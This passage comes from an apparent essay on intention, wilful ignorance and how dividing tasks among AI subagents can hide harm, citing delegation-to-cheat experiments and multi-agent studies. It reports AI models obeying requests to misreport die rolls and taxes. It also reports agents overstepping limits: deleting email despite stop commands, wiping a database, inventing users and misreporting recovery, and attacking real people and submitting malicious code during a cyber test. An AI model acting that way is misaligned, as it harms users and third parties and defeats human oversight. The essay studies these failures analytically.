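Labeling the dial with "honesty" and "cheating" had a much larger effect, lowering the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, while the share who chose ten sixes fell from 31% to 20%.

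The 11% is close to the original 12–16%, but the replication was not independent because two of the researchers worked on both studies. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites the original findings as evidence that the form of delegation matters but does not retest them.

Anscombe's distinction fits this result well. The last setting on the dial produces ten sixes and pays 60 cents whether it is called "cheating" or "profit", yet fewer people chose it when it was called "cheating". Unlike the man with the saw, who did not know who owned the plank, the participants with the preview could see the false numbers, and they still responded to the name.

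It is harder to say why. The word "cheating" may have made people face a description they already suspected was accurate and were happy to avoid. Or they may have learned from it that the researchers disapproved. Engelmann and colleagues themselves ask what could be wrong with maximising profit in a paid online experiment, and participants who saw the neutral names rated a high setting as more permissible. Somebody who thought the game allowed false reports intended to report falsely but did not intend to cheat.

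### Hints

People usually instruct AI systems in ordinary language, so they can hint at what they want as well as order it. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a person and for a chatbot, either of which might report die rolls for them. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they found more requests for partial cheating. Either the readers saw hints that the writers had not intended, or the writers did not admit to hints they had intended.

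Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the machine to do whatever it thought was right and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A friend who received this message would have little doubt what the writer hoped for. A participant in a similar experiment about tax wrote more bluntly, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

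Participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from chatbots than from people. In the tax experiment, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and people to declare 85.0%. Written instructions to the chatbot led to about as much cheating as explicit rules, and far less than the dial did. So the dial probably exaggerates how often people would ask an AI agent to cheat if they had to type the request.

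The people and the language model that received the instructions differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to carry out the instructions in the die-roll game, and gave the same instructions to the language model GPT-4. When the writer had asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the people obeyed fully, and GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In the tax experiment, the figures were 26% and 61%. People and GPT-4 each declared all of the income in 35% of cases, but people often compromised by declaring only part of it, which GPT-4 hardly ever did.

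In further tests with the die-roll game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the fully dishonest instructions and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. The three models still usually obeyed when reminded that misreporting a roll is dishonest, but an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message worked. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, points out that somebody who wants to cheat has no reason to add the ban.

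An obedient machine also makes it easier for a principal to avoid learning what an instruction involves. A clerk who refuses to report ten sixes will probably explain that the report would be a lie, and after that conversation the principal can't claim that nobody mentioned lying.

### The chairman who was told

Some principals hear about the harm and go ahead anyway. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, described one to people in a Manhattan park. A vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment.

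Knobe asked 78 people about the chairman. Of those who read the "harm" version of the story, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then told 42 other people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill and says that he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the move put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, 77% said that he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said that he had done that intentionally.

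Both men are principals, since other people run the programme and climb the hill for them. In *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011), the philosopher Richard Holton notes that later studies found the same asymmetry in other languages and in children as young as four.

This seems to count against the plan view. The chairman would have been just as happy with a programme that made the same money and left the environment alone, so neither the harm nor the help is part of his plan. Most people agree that the help was unintentional but think the harm was intentional. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides explanations of this difference into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't.

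Knobe suggests that people call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones because they are readier to blame than to praise. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more praise or blame participants gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

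Holton appeals to norms instead. Someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but following a norm intentionally requires being guided by it. The chairman knowingly broke a norm against harming the environment, whereas no norm about helping it guided him. Edouard Machery argues in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008) that we treat the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in exchange for profit. Similarly, if a thirsty man buys a large drink without caring that it now costs a dollar more, we still say he paid the extra dollar intentionally.

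The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offer an explanation that doesn't require changing the concept of intention. They argue that people avoid saying the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally because it sounds like letting him off. Knobe notes in a reply that they accept the finding about how people use the word "intentionally".

If Adams and Steadman are right, the experiment doesn't count against the plan view. The view can also be true if one of the other explanations is right, because doing something intentionally may not require *intending* to do it. Bratman, whose analysis Knobe mentions, allows that people sometimes bring about side effects intentionally. A defender of the plan view can agree with the 82% that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and still deny that he intended to harm it. Holton's explanation also applies to promises. A manager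 who sends the letters knowing that they break the firm's promise breaks it intentionally, even if the plan doesn't need the disputed debts.

### When the AI chooses the means

The chairman approved a particular programme, whereas a user may give an AI system only a goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about a user who asks an AI system to generate money without saying how. The system hacks into bank accounts. In one experiment with about 160 people, some read this story and others read versions in which the user had specified either more or less than this. They rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses, and how much blame each deserved.

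| What happened in the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack accounts | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Users who set the goal and left the means open got almost the same ratings as users who had not asked for money. Users who named the crime got very different ratings.

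In another experiment, the AI had two parts. A language model worked out how to hack the accounts and directed an "agentic tool" that carried out the steps. When the user had made the same harmless request for money, the user's rating as a cause was only 25, compared with 51 for a single AI, and blame fell from 50 to 28. When the user had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI in two made little difference to the user's ratings. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts, leaving less for the user. Ratings of how well the user could have foreseen the losses also fell, from 42 to 18. That is hard to justify, because the user knew no less in one story than in the other. (The comparison is between two experiments with different participants, so its exact size may not mean much.)

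None of these questions asked whether the user *intended* the hacking, and a user who innocently asks for money plainly didn't. The low ratings may be fair to that user. We would also need to give participants a story about a user who suspected the AI would commit a crime and deliberately avoided asking. A principal who wanted to avoid blame would still find these results encouraging, particularly the ones about dividing up the AI.

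### Preferring not to know

Suppose that Knobe's vice-president says, "It will help us increase profits, but it will also..." and the chairman raises a hand, approves the programme and leaves the room. Lawyers call this *wilful ignorance* or *wilful blindness*, which means suspecting that something is true and deliberately avoiding finding out.

The traveller who carried a suitcase with diamonds in the lining had no suspicions. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the border from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he did not know what was in it, and there was evidence that he had avoided looking. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for *knowingly* bringing in the drug. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person counts as knowing a fact if they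 are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe that it isn't.

The US Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He failed to find the competitor's patent. Like the third subagent in the case of the overdue accounts, he did his job properly with the facts he had. The Court treated the company as knowing about the infringement. Under its test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Taking a known risk, which lawyers call recklessness, is not enough.

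Anthony Kennedy dissented in both cases, first as an appeals judge and later as a Supreme Court justice. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote in the second. He is surely right about the ordinary meaning of "know". Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a compartment contains drugs does not know that it does. The philosopher Alexander Sarch, in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), accepts that treating willful blindness as knowledge is a legal fiction, but thinks the fiction is acceptable when the ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge would have been.

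A person can also avoid learning that a description fits his act without intending the act under that description. If the man with the saw notices paint on the end of the plank, remembers that Smith marks his timber with paint, and takes care not to turn it over, he intends to stay ignorant, but he may not care whose plank it is. If asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can truthfully say that he didn't know it was Smith's, but not that the idea hadn't occurred to him. Anscombe's test works best when people either know that a description fits or have never thought of it, and this man has thought of it without knowing whether it fits.

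A good reason to treat wilful ignorance as a separate fault is that someone can commit it without doing any harm. Suppose the second manager suspects that many of the debts are in dispute and tells the system to keep the notes out of its reports, but in fact none are. The letters break no promise, and there was no dispute for the manager to know about, but the manager still did something wrong by refusing to look. If there are disputes, the manager both commits this fault and breaks the promise.

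How bad the fault is depends partly on why the person avoided the facts. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), distinguishes foxes, who avoid knowing so that they can go ahead and deny everything later, from ostriches, who fear learning something that would oblige them to stop and might well have stopped if they had learned it. Asking what someone would have done with full knowledge helps us decide how much to blame them, but it can't settle what they intended. Knobe's chairman, for example, went ahead with full knowledge, but the harm was still not part of his plan.

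### What the views imply about the second manager

On the instrument view, a manager who avoids learning the details has still broken the promise, because the manager's request led to the letters. Carro and Lagnado's participants apparently don't think of causes this way, since they gave users much lower ratings when the AI chose the means. The instrument view identifies what the manager intended by asking "Why?", but someone who has arranged to know very little can give an innocent answer about the letters. Asking why the manager kept the notes out of the reports is more revealing.

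The authorisation view handles hints well, at least when the agent is human. Under the American rules on agency, agents may do what they reasonably understand their principal to want. "I would not be too sad" gives a person fair reason to think the writer wants inflated reports, and "I don't want to know how you do it" can have the same effect. But the view is easy to exploit if authorisation means whatever is in a written record. As Rahwan points out in the interview, we can't tell from a log containing the words "maximize my profit" whether the user had an innocent goal or was quietly asking the machine to cheat.

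On the plan view, what the second manager intends depends on whether the plan needs money from the disputed debts. Two managers can therefore give the same instruction with the same suspicion and intend different things. This seems right to me, and it explains why we need a separate fault. Without one, the manager who doesn't need the money would be blamed too little.

It is hard to find out what a principal believed. Asking afterwards is not much use, because by then the principal has a reason to give an innocent answer. Köbis and colleagues asked the people who wrote instructions which numbers they expected the agent to report, and an AI system could ask its principal a similar question before starting work. It could also warn the manager that some customers may dispute their debts and offer to leave those customers out. If the manager then tells it to write to everyone, there will be a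 record of what the manager suspected, though the reason for including those customers may still be unclear.

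## How dividing a task can hide the harm in it

An AI system can warn its principal about disputed debts only if some part of it knows of the disputes or thinks to ask about them. In the case of the overdue accounts, the system read both the ledger and the customer charter but never connected the two. A single clerk could have connected them, so dividing the task seems to have hidden the harm.

Dividing the task doesn't stop the letters from breaking the promise, but it may leave nobody in a position to see that they do.

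### The argument in steps

A description of an act is *local* if one subagent can tell from its own instructions and data that the description is true. It is *joint* if someone can tell this only by combining facts from different parts of the task. "Sending a letter to 400 addresses" is local, because the third subagent has both the letter and the addresses. "Breaking the firm's promise" is joint, but it would have been local if one subagent had done the whole job. So whether a description is local depends on both the act and how the orchestrator divides the task.

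The argument that decomposition hides harm goes like this:

1. To recognise a harm, someone has to see that a harm description is true of the act.
2. Some harm descriptions are joint.
3. Decomposition gives each subagent the facts that its own part requires, and so separates the facts behind a joint description.
4. So no subagent recognises the harm.
5. The principal knows the goal but not these facts, and doesn't recognise the harm either.
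6. So dividing a task can lead a system to do harm that nobody involved recognises, although a single agent doing the same task would have recognised it.

Three facts together show that the firm is breaking a promise: some customers dispute their debts, the firm has promised not to pursue disputed debts, and a demand for payment is going to those customers.

| | Knows who disputes a debt | Knows the promise | Knows that a demand is going out |
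|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Orchestrator | No | No | Yes |
| First subagent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second subagent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third subagent | No | No | Yes |

No row has three yeses, so the conclusion is true of this case. But several of the steps are weaker than they look.

To recognise a harm, a subagent must see that a harm description is true, but it needs only a suspicion to give a warning. The second subagent read a promise about disputed debts while writing a demand for payment. It didn't know whether any of the 400 customers had a dispute, but it could tell from the promise that it should ask. It could have added to its report that the letter should not go to anyone who disputes the debt. So even if no subagent can recognise the harm, one of them may be able to prevent it.

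The argument also needs more than the claim that some harm descriptions are joint. A harmful act usually has several harm descriptions, and a subagent needs only one of them to recognize the harm. If the second subagent had threatened the customers with prison, any reader of the letter would have seen something wrong with it, whatever they knew about the disputes. Decomposition hides a harm completely only if it makes *every* harm description joint. The mailing comes close to failing this condition, because the first subagent could have predicted that the firm would ask sixty customers to pay debts they dispute. Firms often do this legitimately, so the description doesn't establish a harm, but a careful clerk would have mentioned it.

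The argument depends mostly on the third step, which says that decomposition separates the facts. This separation is partly deliberate. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models instruct subagents, and scores them by a "need-only rule", under which each role should receive exactly the facts that its stated job requires. The rule makes sense because irrelevant text can make a subagent's work worse, and because a programmer who sees the examiner's private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

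The information a job requires depends on how the job is described. If the first subagent's job is "listing the overdue accounts", the third subagent doesn't need the notes about disputes. If the job is "listing the accounts to which the firm may send a demand", the notes and the charter are both essential. An orchestrator that follows the need-only rule perfectly will therefore separate the facts under one description and bring them together under the other.

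Decomposition only partly explains the manager's ignorance, since a manager who gives the whole job to a clerk doesn't read the ledger either. But decomposition removes the clerk, who would probably have mentioned the disputes.

### Facts that meet by chance

A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. It is only an illustration, and its assumptions are false in ways that matter. Suppose that recognising a harm takes $k$ facts, and that each fact independently reaches one of $n$ subagents at random. Whichever subagent receives the first fact, each of the other $k-1$ facts has a probability of $1/n$ of reaching the same one. So all the facts meet in one subagent with probability

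$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k-1} = n^{1-k}.$$

Three facts meet with probability 1/9 if there are three subagents, and 1/100 if there are ten.

A subagent can also pass along a warning, such as "leave out anyone who disputes the debt". If the warning survives each handover with probability 0.9, it survives five with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The 0.9 is invented, but researchers have begun to measure how often real systems lose instructions.

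Dividing a task among more agents can make a local harm easier to recognise, even though it can make a joint harm harder to recognise. Suppose ten agents read the letter that threatens customers with prison, and each independently notices the problem with probability 0.2. The probability that at least one notices is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89, compared with 0.2 for a single reader.

### Where the assumptions fail

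In the overdue accounts, all three subagents know that a demand is going out, so only the facts about the disputes and the promise have to reach the same subagent. The model gives this a probability of 1/3 rather than 1/9. More generally, a fact can reach several subagents. Suppose each of three facts independently reaches each subagent with probability 1/2. The probability that at least one subagent has all three is 0.33 with three subagents and 0.74 with ten. Adding subagents now helps, because each one might receive all three facts.

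Orchestrators choose which facts to give each subagent, but they sometimes leave out facts it needs and sometimes include facts it doesn't. Sun and colleagues gave 33 commercial models lists of roles and facts and asked them to match the facts to the roles or write each role's instructions. On average, the models got everything right in only 17.2% of attempts, and the best, GPT-5.5, did so in 62.0%. When matching facts to roles, they gave a role a fact it didn't need about twice per scenario. The need-only rule counts these as errors, but such an error could have kept the firm from breaking its promise. If the orchestrator had carelessly passed the ledger's notes to the subagent writing the letter, that subagent would have had all three facts.

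The models also left out background that several roles needed, between 12% and 45% of the time depending on the role and the arrangement of the team. In nine of the ten arrangements, roles that reviewed work lacked the background more often than roles that did the work. This makes harm harder to catch, since people often add a reviewer to notice what everyone else has overlooked.

The model also assumes that subagents don't talk to one another. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studies what happens when they do. In one task, four agents have to choose among three destinations in an emergency. All four know that people can reach West City over a bridge and that its hotels have supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream will release water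 in a minute. "Sending people over a bridge that is about to flood" is a joint description, and both of these agents must mention what they know before the group can find out that it applies.

Agents that each hold only some of the facts often fail to combine them, even when they can talk to each other. Across 15 language models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The groups tended to agree on the answer suggested by the facts that all their members had in common. In tests with GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. People have the same trouble. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after talking, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

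Li and colleagues designed the tasks so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, and the facts shared in ordinary work may be less misleading. But their agents had an easier task than our subagents in another respect, because they knew what question they were supposed to answer. Nobody had asked our subagents whether the letters would break a promise.

Even when the facts are brought together, agents may not recognise what they mean. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among groups of two to a hundred agents, which could send each other messages. On the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number in the combined data, the best model's answers were close enough to correct 88% of the time but exactly correct only 62%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often had the information and failed to put it together, but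 a nearly correct answer is only indirect evidence of that. By contrast, when Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Combining a few short facts, as the broken promise requires, is easier than sorting numbers held by a hundred agents. Most of the models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may well be better at combining the facts they have and requesting those they lack, but however well a model reasons, it can't combine facts it never receives.

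The result for local harms depends on the readers being independent, and subagents are often copies of one model. If all ten copies notice the threat or all ten miss it, ten readers are no better than one. Or suppose half of all harmful letters contain a kind of threat that the model never notices, and each copy has an independent 0.4 chance of noticing the threat in each of the other letters. Each reader still catches 20% of harmful letters, but ten readers together catch about 50%, rather than the 89% they would catch if they were fully independent.

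### When the orchestrator sees everything

The argument assumes that nobody above the subagents has all the facts. An orchestrator that received the full ledger and the full charter would be in the same position as the single clerk. It already knows about the demand, so even if it learned of the disputes and the promise independently, each with probability 0.9, it would have all three facts with probability 0.81. This probability doesn't fall as the number of subagents grows, whereas the chance that two randomly assigned facts go to the same subagent falls from 1/3 with three subagents to 1/10 with ten.

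But orchestrators use subagents partly to avoid reading everything themselves. A long ledger takes up space in the orchestrator's context, and a dispute recorded on one line may be easy to overlook. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the model had every fact in front of it when it wrote the instructions but still left out things its subagents needed.

It may be better to ask subagents for the right information than for everything. Li and colleagues compared several ways of getting agents to share facts that only one of them has. In one, an extra agent acted as a secretary, summarising what the others had disclosed in each round. In another, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong.

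| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary summarises | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives facts and a reason for doubt | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

A secretary can summarise only what the agents have said, which may be why it helped GPT-4.1 so little. Asking an agent for a reason for doubt gives it a chance to mention a fact that nobody has requested. If the orchestrator had asked the first subagent for one reason writing to these customers might be a mistake, the sixty disputes would have been an obvious answer.

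Once the orchestrator has all three facts, dividing the task no longer explains the harm. If it sends the letters anyway, it has either failed to notice what the facts imply or gone ahead despite them. It is then like the subagent that had read both the ledger and the charter, and we can ask whether it needed the fifteen payments to reach its target. The manager still doesn't know about the disputes unless the orchestrator mentions them.

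### Intermediaries in human organisations

People divided tasks in this way long before there were AI agents. In 1981 the philosopher John Lachs described the *mediation of action*, in which someone else performs my action for me and stands between me and it. The sociologist Bauman (1989) quotes Lachs at length in writing about how a modern bureaucracy could carry out the Holocaust. According to Lachs, there are "many acts no one consciously appropriates". The act exists only in words or in the imagination for the person on whose behalf it is done. The person who does it thinks of it as someone else's act and of himself as a blameless instrument. Lachs says we recognise gross injustices when we see them, but are amazed that they came about when "each of us did none but harmless acts".

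That last phrase is close to the decomposition argument, but it conflates two situations. The first subagent's act was harmless because listing overdue accounts breaks no promise. The third subagent's act was harmless only under the descriptions available to it, so the system did not break the promise through harmless acts alone.

Lachs also thinks that without first-hand experience of our actions, knowing in the abstract that something is evil doesn't reliably guide or move us. This claim is about people who know the description under which their act is harmful but feel too little about it, whereas the decomposition argument is about people who don't know that description.

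Bauman's examples involve both problems. He quotes the historian Raul Hilberg's remark that most participants in the genocide never fired a rifle at a child or poured gas into a gas chamber. They wrote memoranda, drew up blueprints and talked on the telephone. Bauman says that the causal connections between such work and the murders were hard to see. (Long chains were also a problem for Lusson's account of acting on someone else's demand, because a principal can't count on every link.) But Bauman adds that people tend not to examine a causal chain to its end unless they have to, which is closer to wilful ignorance than to a lack of facts. And the men who shot victims knew what they were doing; Bauman says the Nazis moved from shooting to gassing to spare the killers the sight of the killing.

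Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested the claim about experience in *Only giving orders?*. They had women take turns as a commander, an agent and a "victim". In one condition, the agent freely chose whether to press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. In another, the commander gave the order, and a shock earned money for both the commander and the agent. After each key press, the commander and the agent each estimated the delay before a tone sounded. People tend to judge this delay to be shorter when they feel they caused the outcome.

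Agents estimated 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders gave almost the same estimates when giving orders (477) as when just watching (475). So by this measure, when one person ordered another to act, neither had the usual sense of having caused the result. The same women also ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they chose to give as free agents (29.2).

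Yet the commanders rated themselves 81.5% responsible on average, not reliably different from the 89% for people who chose and pressed the key themselves. They consciously accepted the act as their own, contrary to what Lachs would lead us to expect. The interval measure may partly reflect who physically pressed the key. The experiment supports a modest version of Lachs's claim, that giving orders weakens the feeling of agency without removing the knowledge of what one has done.

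Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) replaced the person pressing the key with a simple robot in some rounds of a later experiment, reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*. Commanders ordered about 22 shocks out of 60 whether a person or a robot pressed the key. Sense of agency did not differ between these cases, or between commanders and people who only passed on the experimenter's orders. Some brain regions associated with empathy responded less strongly to the victim's shock in commanders and intermediaries than in people who delivered shocks directly, but that comparison combines scans from a separate study with scans of only 23 people from the new one. Everyone in both experiments could see that an order to give a shock would hurt somebody, so neither experiment tests what happens when the description of the act leaves out the harm.

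### Accepting someone else's description

The American psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied how people come to think of their own actions under one description rather than another. In their 1987 theory of *action identification*, people can identify an action at lower or higher levels. Someone ringing a doorbell may think of it as moving a finger or as finding out whether anybody is home. People generally prefer a higher-level description, but turn to the details when an action becomes difficult. They are then readier to accept a new higher-level description of what they are doing.

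Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues had tested the last idea in *The emergence of action* (1984). Some people drank coffee from unwieldy cups and had to concentrate on how they were drinking it, while others had normal cups. The researchers suggested to some in each group that drinking coffee was really making themselves seek stimulation, and to the rest that it was making themselves avoid it. Those with unwieldy cups were more likely to accept the suggestion, and they turned the music they were listening to up or down accordingly.

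This adds to the decomposition argument because a worker who sees only the details of a job may both lack the harm description and readily accept a harmless one from whoever assigns the work. An employee who spends the day checking addresses might believe that the job is "helping customers settle their accounts". The experiments were on people and don't show that language models are suggestible in this way. But a subagent that starts afresh has little besides its instructions and data, so it has little basis for describing the task differently from the orchestrator.

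Telling every subagent what the task is for may help it think of the right question, but doesn't supply the missing fact. In Anscombe's terms, it gives the subagent more answers to the question "Why?" The third subagent would learn that it is sending letters to cut the number of overdue accounts, and perhaps that the manager wants cash before the bank's review. However many of these answers it gets, it won't learn about the broken promise from them, because the broken promise is not one of the manager's reasons.

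### When the loss is systematic

Suppose the firm sends ten mailings. If the three facts were distributed among subagents at random, there would be a 1/9 chance each time that one subagent would get all three, and a 69% chance of this happening at least once in ten mailings. An alert subagent might then stop the practice. But if the orchestrator always asks the first subagent for names, addresses and amounts, the disputes stay in the ledger every time, and repeating the mailing doesn't make the problem more likely to be noticed.

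Dividing a task hides harm systematically when the harm is joint, meaning that recognizing it requires combining facts, and a fixed rule for dividing the work gives those facts to different subagents. Running the task again or using more capable subagents with the same instructions doesn't help. If facts are instead lost by accident, repeating a warning or sending it by two routes helps. If the harm is local, one subagent has all the facts needed to recognize it, although every copy of a model may still overlook the same thing.

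Dividing a task can also reveal a harm. An orchestrator could give one subagent the sole job of comparing the list with the firm's promises, and that subagent might well do better than a clerk with 400 letters to post. But someone has to think of checking the promises. Anyone who already knows about the disputes can also divide the task to keep the facts apart. The spiteful manager could ask for a list without notes and a letter written by an agent that never sees the list, and the subagents could not distinguish these instructions from ordinary, efficient ones.

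## Lost instructions and unrecognised harm in AI systems

The invented case of the overdue accounts shows that dividing a task can hide a harm, but not how this happens in working AI systems or whether an agent that saw the harm would stop. The evidence on these points covers three failures that look much the same to whoever is harmed. An agent may never receive a description of the harm. It may start with a description or a constraint and then lose it, for example when the system shortens its own records. Or it may have the description throughout and go ahead anyway. Fuller instructions can supply a missing description and better memory can preserve one, but neither helps when an agent has the description and still goes ahead.

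### What subagents are not told

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a research tool built on the company's Claude models. A lead agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel. At first the engineers let the lead agent write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that the lead agent has to give each subagent a goal, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

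The third subagent in our example had nearly everything on the engineers' list. Its goal was to send the letter, and its limits were the 400 addresses. The list is meant to prevent gaps and duplication in the work, and it doesn't include who might be hurt by the result. The limits could include a rule against writing to customers with disputes, but only if the orchestrator identifies the need for one.

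Developers also leave information out on purpose. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a full order history and the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic recommends this when the smaller job produces a lot of mostly irrelevant text and there are clear criteria for what to extract. Listing the overdue accounts fits that advice, since "names, addresses and amounts" is a clear criterion. The orchestrator could not tell from the list that anything important was missing.

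In the research tool, nobody could correct this partway through, because the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another. Anthropic warned that such systems are a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context. But someone who doesn't know about the disputes wouldn't see that a mailing is that kind of work. Developers accept these drawbacks because dividing the work can greatly improve results. On Anthropic's internal research test, the system with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent.

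An agent can also receive a false description, as if someone had told the man with the saw that the plank was his own. Anthropic investigated four incidents involving cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built for Claude. The tests presented the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. More instructions of the same kind would only have made the false description more convincing.

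People who intend harm can exploit missing context deliberately, since models may refuse a harmful request less often when it reaches them in parts.

### Constraints lost on the way

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an AI agent, OpenClaw, access to her email to sort her messages. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent's memory system dropped that constraint, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue sent commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she shut down the process by hand.

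Yue's agent lost the instruction without passing it to anyone else. An agent that works for a long time can't keep everything in the text it works from, so many systems replace the older text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The agent in effect hands the job over to itself. To guard against losing its plan, the lead agent in Anthropic's research tool saved it at the start, because the system would cut off any text beyond 200,000 tokens.

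Losing a constraint is worse in one way than losing a fact. An agent without a customer's address will notice that it can't send the letter, but an agent without Yue's second sentence still has a request that looks complete. Constraints may also be particularly easy to lose, because a summary that aims to help the agent finish its job has little reason to keep a sentence that only holds the agent back. (This last point is a conjecture, and Huang doesn't explain why the memory system dropped the sentence.)

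Yue's intentions and her authorisation stayed the same throughout. She never intended the agent's acts under the description "deleting my messages", and nothing that happened in the agent's memory could change that. The agent's response to her stop commands is harder to classify. If they reached the agent while it was working, it ignored a clear and recent instruction, and a better memory would not have helped.

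Huang describes another case that is hard to classify. An investor spent days building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit and wrote his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives, made up four thousand users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. The capital letters show that the constraints were once in the agent's instructions, but not that they were still there on the ninth day.

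Huang's explanation is that people authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A user might approve dozens of individually plausible steps without learning where they lead. In our terms, the harm description is joint, but the facts behind it are spread over time rather than across subagents.

Two cases retold in an essay can't show how common such losses are. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures in 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted cases in which an agent carried out a task in ways its user did not expect, and left out cases in which it wasn't capable of doing the task. A language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories,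 including overstepping the user's authority and giving a false account of what the agent had done.

That is just under 3% of the posts, but it isn't a failure rate, because people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and the language model found only about two thirds of the failures in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. The categories also describe what users saw, so a constraint that never reached the agent and one it ignored can end up in the same category.

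Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice, and users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who had not. These ratings are opinions, not tests of what people notice. If they are right, a principal who judges an agent by complaints will hear too little about the most severe failures.

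### An agent told that its target was real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they did not instruct the models to avoid using it.

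In ten of UK AISI's 122 runs of the exercise, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of these runs, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

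Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. So perhaps, like the man with the saw, it didn't know that its action was harmful under another description. If so, telling it that the people were real should have stopped it.

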